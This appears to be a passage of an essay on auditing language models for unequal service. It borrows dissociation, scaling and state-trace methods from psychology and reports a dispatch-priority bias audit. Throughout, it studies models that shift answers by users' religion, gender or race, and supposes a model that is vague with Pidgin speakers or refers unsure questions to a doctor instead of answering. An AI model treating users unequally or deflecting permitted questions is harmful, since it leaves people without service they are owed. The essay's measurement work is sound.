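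A double dissociation is harder to explain away than a single one. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes the classic example, in which patients with damage to Broca's area have trouble producing speech, while patients with damage to Wernicke's area have trouble understanding it. If comprehension were simply the harder task, the first group should have trouble with it too. Schmidt and Biafora (2023) give the general argument in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*. Suppose two scores depend on a single quantity and neither ever falls when that quantity rises. If one score falls, the quantity must have fallen, so the other score cannot have risen.

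Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, compare the measures to barometers. A steady reading shows that the air pressure has not changed only if the barometer never sticks. A double dissociation requires only that the barometers do not systematically move the wrong way. Many measures used in audits of language models can stick, such as tests that a strong model nearly always passes.

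Even a double dissociation does not show that one cause is a competence gap and the other a disposition. Suppose a mention of the stall makes the model write shorter answers. The trader would miss more warnings about medicines but might get better answers to questions that call for a single line. One learned habit would have caused both changes. Ashby and Bamber make a related point about psychological models, which can produce double dissociations even with only one system.

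### Is three points less than ten?

Suppose a model's share of good answers falls from 98% to 95% on tax when the user mentions the stall, and from 70% to 60% on medicines. In percentage points, the loss on medicines is over three times as large. In log-odds, the order is reversed:

tax: ln(0.98/0.02) − ln(0.95/0.05) = 3.89 − 2.94 = 0.95

medicines: ln(0.70/0.30) − ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44

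The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus drew attention to this problem in 1978. Two factors can have separate, additive effects on one scale and appear to interact on another, as *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* explains. *Discourse on measurement* (Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an experiment in which people gradually forget a list of words. The share they recall falls by 0.16 if they learned the list well and by 0.30 if they learned it poorly. Both groups could still have lost the same amount of memory strength, because recall need not rise in a straight line with strength.

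Percentage points are the better scale for harm, because ten extra bad answers in every hundred hurt more people than three, if the answers matter equally. But there is no special reason to prefer either scale for measuring how much the mention of the stall changed inside the model. An auditor who says that the model "singles out" medicines is using percentage points to settle a question about causes.

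Some conclusions hold whatever scale is used. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* notes that a suitable rescaling can remove an interaction if the lines on its graph do not cross. Rescaling cannot remove a crossing, because stretching or squeezing a scale never changes which of two scores is higher. If the trader gets better answers than the accountant on market rules and worse ones on medicines, that remains true in points, log-odds or any other scale that keeps the scores in order.

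### Do the points fall on one line?

State-trace analysis extends this idea to more than two conditions. The researcher plots the score on one task against the score on the other, with one point for each condition. If a single quantity drives both scores upwards, the points should fall on a line that may bend but never turns down. If the points reliably break that pattern, at least two quantities are varying.

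Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, used the method to re-examine well-known evidence for two kinds of thinking. In one experiment, people judged whether arguments were logically valid. Under time pressure, the logic of an argument affected their answers less and the believability of its conclusion affected them more, which seemed to show a fast, intuitive process taking over from a slow, deliberate one. But when Stephens and colleagues plotted the results with time pressure against those without it, the points for the four kinds of argument fell very close to a single rising line, so one quantity, such as how strong an argument seems, could explain them all.

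At most six of 16 tests of reasoning data required more than one underlying quantity to explain the results, and those six did so only if people's scores varied very little. Of 63 datasets on how people learn categories, 10 required more than one. Even among 13 datasets that earlier researchers had cited as showing different, often opposite, effects on two kinds of learning, only one did. In that experiment, pressure to perform helped people learn categories that no simple rule describes but hurt their learning of rule-based ones.

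Ashby (2019), in *State-trace analysis is misinterpreted and misapplied*, replied that this reanalysis gives no evidence for or against multiple systems. Ashby and Bamber later proved part of this argument by showing that a single rising line rules out a double dissociation but is compatible with single dissociations, the kind most of the category-learning studies had predicted. So "disappearing" is too strong a word. Stephens and colleagues themselves accept that a single line does not prove a single process, and some of the experiments had too few conditions to reveal a second process. It is safer to conclude that the original results never required two processes.

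The method does sometimes find more than one quantity, as *Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings* (2022) reports for Chinese participants' recognition of own-race and other-race faces. The paper also warns that two quantities can produce a single line if both scores depend on them in the same way, so the researchers also plotted the data differently. Their result fits a mixed account of the other-race effect, but counting the quantities cannot show that one of them is motivation.

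For the trader, an auditor could make English questions progressively harder to read and use the results to draw the line that a general loss of understanding would follow. These figures are invented:

| Version of the questions | Tax | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 90% |
| English with misspellings | 88% | 78% |
| Badly garbled English | 78% | 62% |
| Pidgin | 93% | 60% |

Pidgin gets better answers than misspelt English on tax but worse ones on medicines. If both differences are real, a general difficulty in reading cannot be the whole explanation. The model may lack medical vocabulary in Pidgin, or it may have learned to be vague with Pidgin speakers about their health. Translating the questions would help to distinguish these explanations. The auditor would also need about 400 answers for each figure. With 100, the 5-point difference on tax could easily be chance, and a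 general difficulty in reading might still explain the results.

If Pidgin had scored 84% and 71%, it would have fallen on the line. That would be weak evidence against a disposition, because a habit of giving Pidgin speakers worse answers to everything would also put Pidgin on the line.

### What would be stronger evidence?

A disposition towards certain users should produce a more specific pattern than a dissociation. The model's answers should change when a prompt includes a cue that is irrelevant to the task, and recover when the auditor removes it. The auditor should alternate prompts with and without the cue, because the company may update its chatbot between tests. Similar results from different cues strengthen the evidence, although names and dialects often change a model's answers in different ways.

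Swapping the cues is a particularly useful test because it can produce a crossing. If the accountant's English message mentions the stall and the trader's mentions the office in Leeds, the accountant should now get the worse answers if the stall triggers a disposition.

The effect should also persist in another language that the model handles equally well. Suppose an auditor varies the cue and the language independently, with these results:

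| Language | Office in Leeds | Stall in Warri | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 70% | 20 | 1.35 |
| Pidgin | 75% | 50% | 25 | 1.10 |

The stall lowers the share of good answers in both languages on either scale. Whether it has a larger effect in Pidgin depends on the scale, because the drop there is larger in percentage points but smaller in log-odds. Because the model is weaker in Pidgin, this pair of languages is a poor choice for the test. English and Mandarin are a better pair for most large models.

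### Emergency calls in English and Mandarin

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, in those two languages. The models read transcripts of invented emergency calls and chose one of five priority levels, from OMEGA (1), which needs no police response, to ECHO (5), for exceptional dangers. Each of 15 scenarios had two versions that differed in one detail about someone's religious appearance, gender or race. Every model classified each version 30 times in each language, giving 19,800 answers. The models had instructions to consider only the incident.

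The detail mattered mostly when the call was ambiguous. In the nine ambiguous scenarios, such as loitering or an abandoned bag, it changed the priority by an average of 0.207 levels, ignoring direction. In the six scenarios with violence in progress, the average was 0.015, and the models assigned DELTA (4) almost regardless of who was involved.

This is a single dissociation, and the five-level scale could have produced it. Suppose a model places each call on a hidden scale of urgency and answers DELTA for anything between 3.5 and 4.5. A detail that adds 0.2 will move a call from 3.4 to 3.6, which changes the answer from BRAVO (3) to DELTA, but it won't change the answer for a call at 4.0. The models may therefore react to the detail in violent calls too, even when their answers don't change. This is another reason to include close decisions in an audit of unequal service.

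The effects often persisted across languages. When a man left a backpack in a subway station, signs that he was Muslim raised the priority by 0.385 levels in English and 0.227 in Mandarin. When a man with a backpack stood near a monument, similar signs lowered the priority by 0.233 levels in English and 0.261 in Mandarin. DeepSeek's ratings moved in both directions, so a simple tendency to treat Muslims as more dangerous cannot explain even that one model's answers.

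Nine scenarios shifted in the same direction in both languages, three shifted in opposite directions and three did not shift. If the directions were random, at least nine of the 12 that shifted would agree about 7% of the time, so this count alone is only moderate evidence. The correlation between the English and Mandarin shifts, across models and scenarios, was 0.555 for religion, 0.453 for race and 0.295 for gender. A few extreme results may have raised the religion figure considerably. For example, Claude lowered the priority of the monument call by 1.667 levels in English and 2 in Mandarin.

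Most of the scenarios also vary the person the call is about. In the scenario closest to unequal service, the caller is being followed home. The models gave women a higher priority than men, by 0.267 levels in English and 0.368 in Mandarin, and no model ranked men higher in either language. Since the incident was the same and the effect appeared in both languages, a lack of skill in one of them is a poor explanation. The models may have treated the situation as more dangerous for a woman. That would still be a learned difference in treatment, though perhaps a defensible one.

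The gender scenarios also have the advantage of comparing a woman with a man, whereas the race scenarios compare "a Black man" with no racial description. Some of the race effect may therefore come from giving the police any description. A version with a White man would have tested this.

Guey and colleagues did not test whether the models handle both languages equally well. The agreement on DELTA in violent calls suggests that the models understood the main events in Mandarin, but those were the easiest calls to understand. Agreement also doesn't mean that the answers were right. The models chose DELTA for one hostage scenario that the researchers describe as an ECHO call. The audit would be stronger if it added calls for which experienced dispatchers agree on the right level, and showed that each model gets as many of them right in Mandarin as in English.

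The significance tests also overstate the evidence. Guey and colleagues turned off random sampling and varied only the opening and closing phrases, using ten pairs. The 30 repetitions behind each result are therefore ten different prompts, each used three times.

### Four parts of unfairness

*Malice, inequality, instability, or ignorance?* (Yang, 2025) divides a model's total risk of discrimination into four parts rather than comparing scores. Bias is overall systematic error, disparity is variation between groups, sensitivity is variation between contexts, and uncertainty is random variation. The method applies the law of total variance, which splits the total spread of results into the spread between categories and the spread within them.

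We can apply the same idea to the quality of answers. Suppose the accountant gets good answers to 90% of questions on both medicines and tax, while the trader gets them to 50% on medicines and 70% on tax. If a good answer counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, the average squared distance from a perfect score is 0.25, and it divides as follows:

| Part | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | (1 − overall average of 0.75)² | 0.0625 |
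| Disparity | Variance between the users' averages, 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.0225 |
| Sensitivity | Average variance between topics for each user | 0.005 |
| Uncertainty | Average of P × (1 − P) | 0.16 |

Disparity is the part that measures unequal service, but it doesn't identify the cause. It would be 0.0225 whether the model misunderstood the trader or dismissed him. It is also proportional to the square of the gap, so narrowing the gap from 30 points to 10 would cut disparity by 89%.

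Sensitivity is more relevant to ability, because a good answer in one context can show that the model has the skill for another. An example from *Bias and Volatility* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which presented the method's forerunner, shows how averages can hide this. A model had an 88% chance of choosing a female-oriented word after "The nurse found that", but a 97% chance of choosing a male-oriented one after "The nurse announced that". If the remaining 3% were all female-oriented, the average chance of a female-oriented word would be about 46%, and a model with two strong, opposite leanings would look almost neutral. For the trader, a similar change of wording could bring back the kidney warning and show that the model had the knowledge to give it.

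Uncertainty is also evidence about ability, since answers that scatter around the right one suggest that the model has partial knowledge. But when answers are scored only as good or bad, their variance, P × (1 − P), follows directly from the share of good ones, P, and adds no information. To detect partial knowledge, the auditor has to look at the answers themselves or take a vote among them.

The four parts of the decomposition describe the pattern of unfairness usefully, but none of them separates missing ability from a disposition. A model that has learned the wrong meaning of a Pidgin word will make the same mistake every time, and the decomposition would count that as systematic error although the cause is ignorance. A model that dismisses the trader in a random half of its answers would have a high uncertainty score, although it knows what to say. The labels can therefore mislead, because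 *Bias and Volatility* likens systematic error to prejudice and variation to vagueness, and Yang's title seems to pair the two with malice and ignorance.

### When a small gap sets off a larger one

All these methods work best when there is one cause, or when the effects of two causes add up. But a competence gap can also trigger a learned response. Suppose the model understands Pidgin slightly less well than English and has learned to refer users to a doctor whenever it is unsure. In the invented figures below, a referral counts as a bad answer because every question deserves an explanation. When the model does explain, 94% of its explanations are good in either language.

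| Measure | English | Pidgin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers if the model always explains | 92% | 87% | 5 points |
| Questions it refers to a doctor | 5% | 30% | 25 points |
| Good answers with the habit of referring | 89% | 66% | 23 points |

Making the model always explain would narrow the gap from 23 points to 5, while making its Pidgin as good as its English would remove the gap entirely. This suggests that the habit causes 18 points of the gap and the competence gap causes all 23. Both calculations are correct, but the shares add up to more than 23 because most of the gap occurs only when both causes are present. There is therefore no single way to divide it between them, though an auditor can still report how much each remedy would narrow it.

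The dispatch audit suggests another way the causes could combine. Details about people mattered mainly when the call left the priority unclear. If a model only half understands a message in Pidgin, a clear question may become ambiguous to it, and mentioning a market stall could then affect an answer that it would not have affected in English. This is an extrapolation, since the ambiguity in the audit came from the events, not the language.

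The auditor could test whether a referral habit treats Pidgin speakers differently by sending English questions with enough misspellings or missing words to make them as hard for the model to interpret as the Pidgin ones. If the model also refers 30% of those, the habit applies to anyone whose message is unclear and is a performance factor that happens to hurt Pidgin speakers. If it refers only 12%, less uncertainty triggers a referral in Pidgin than in English, and that difference is a learned disposition.
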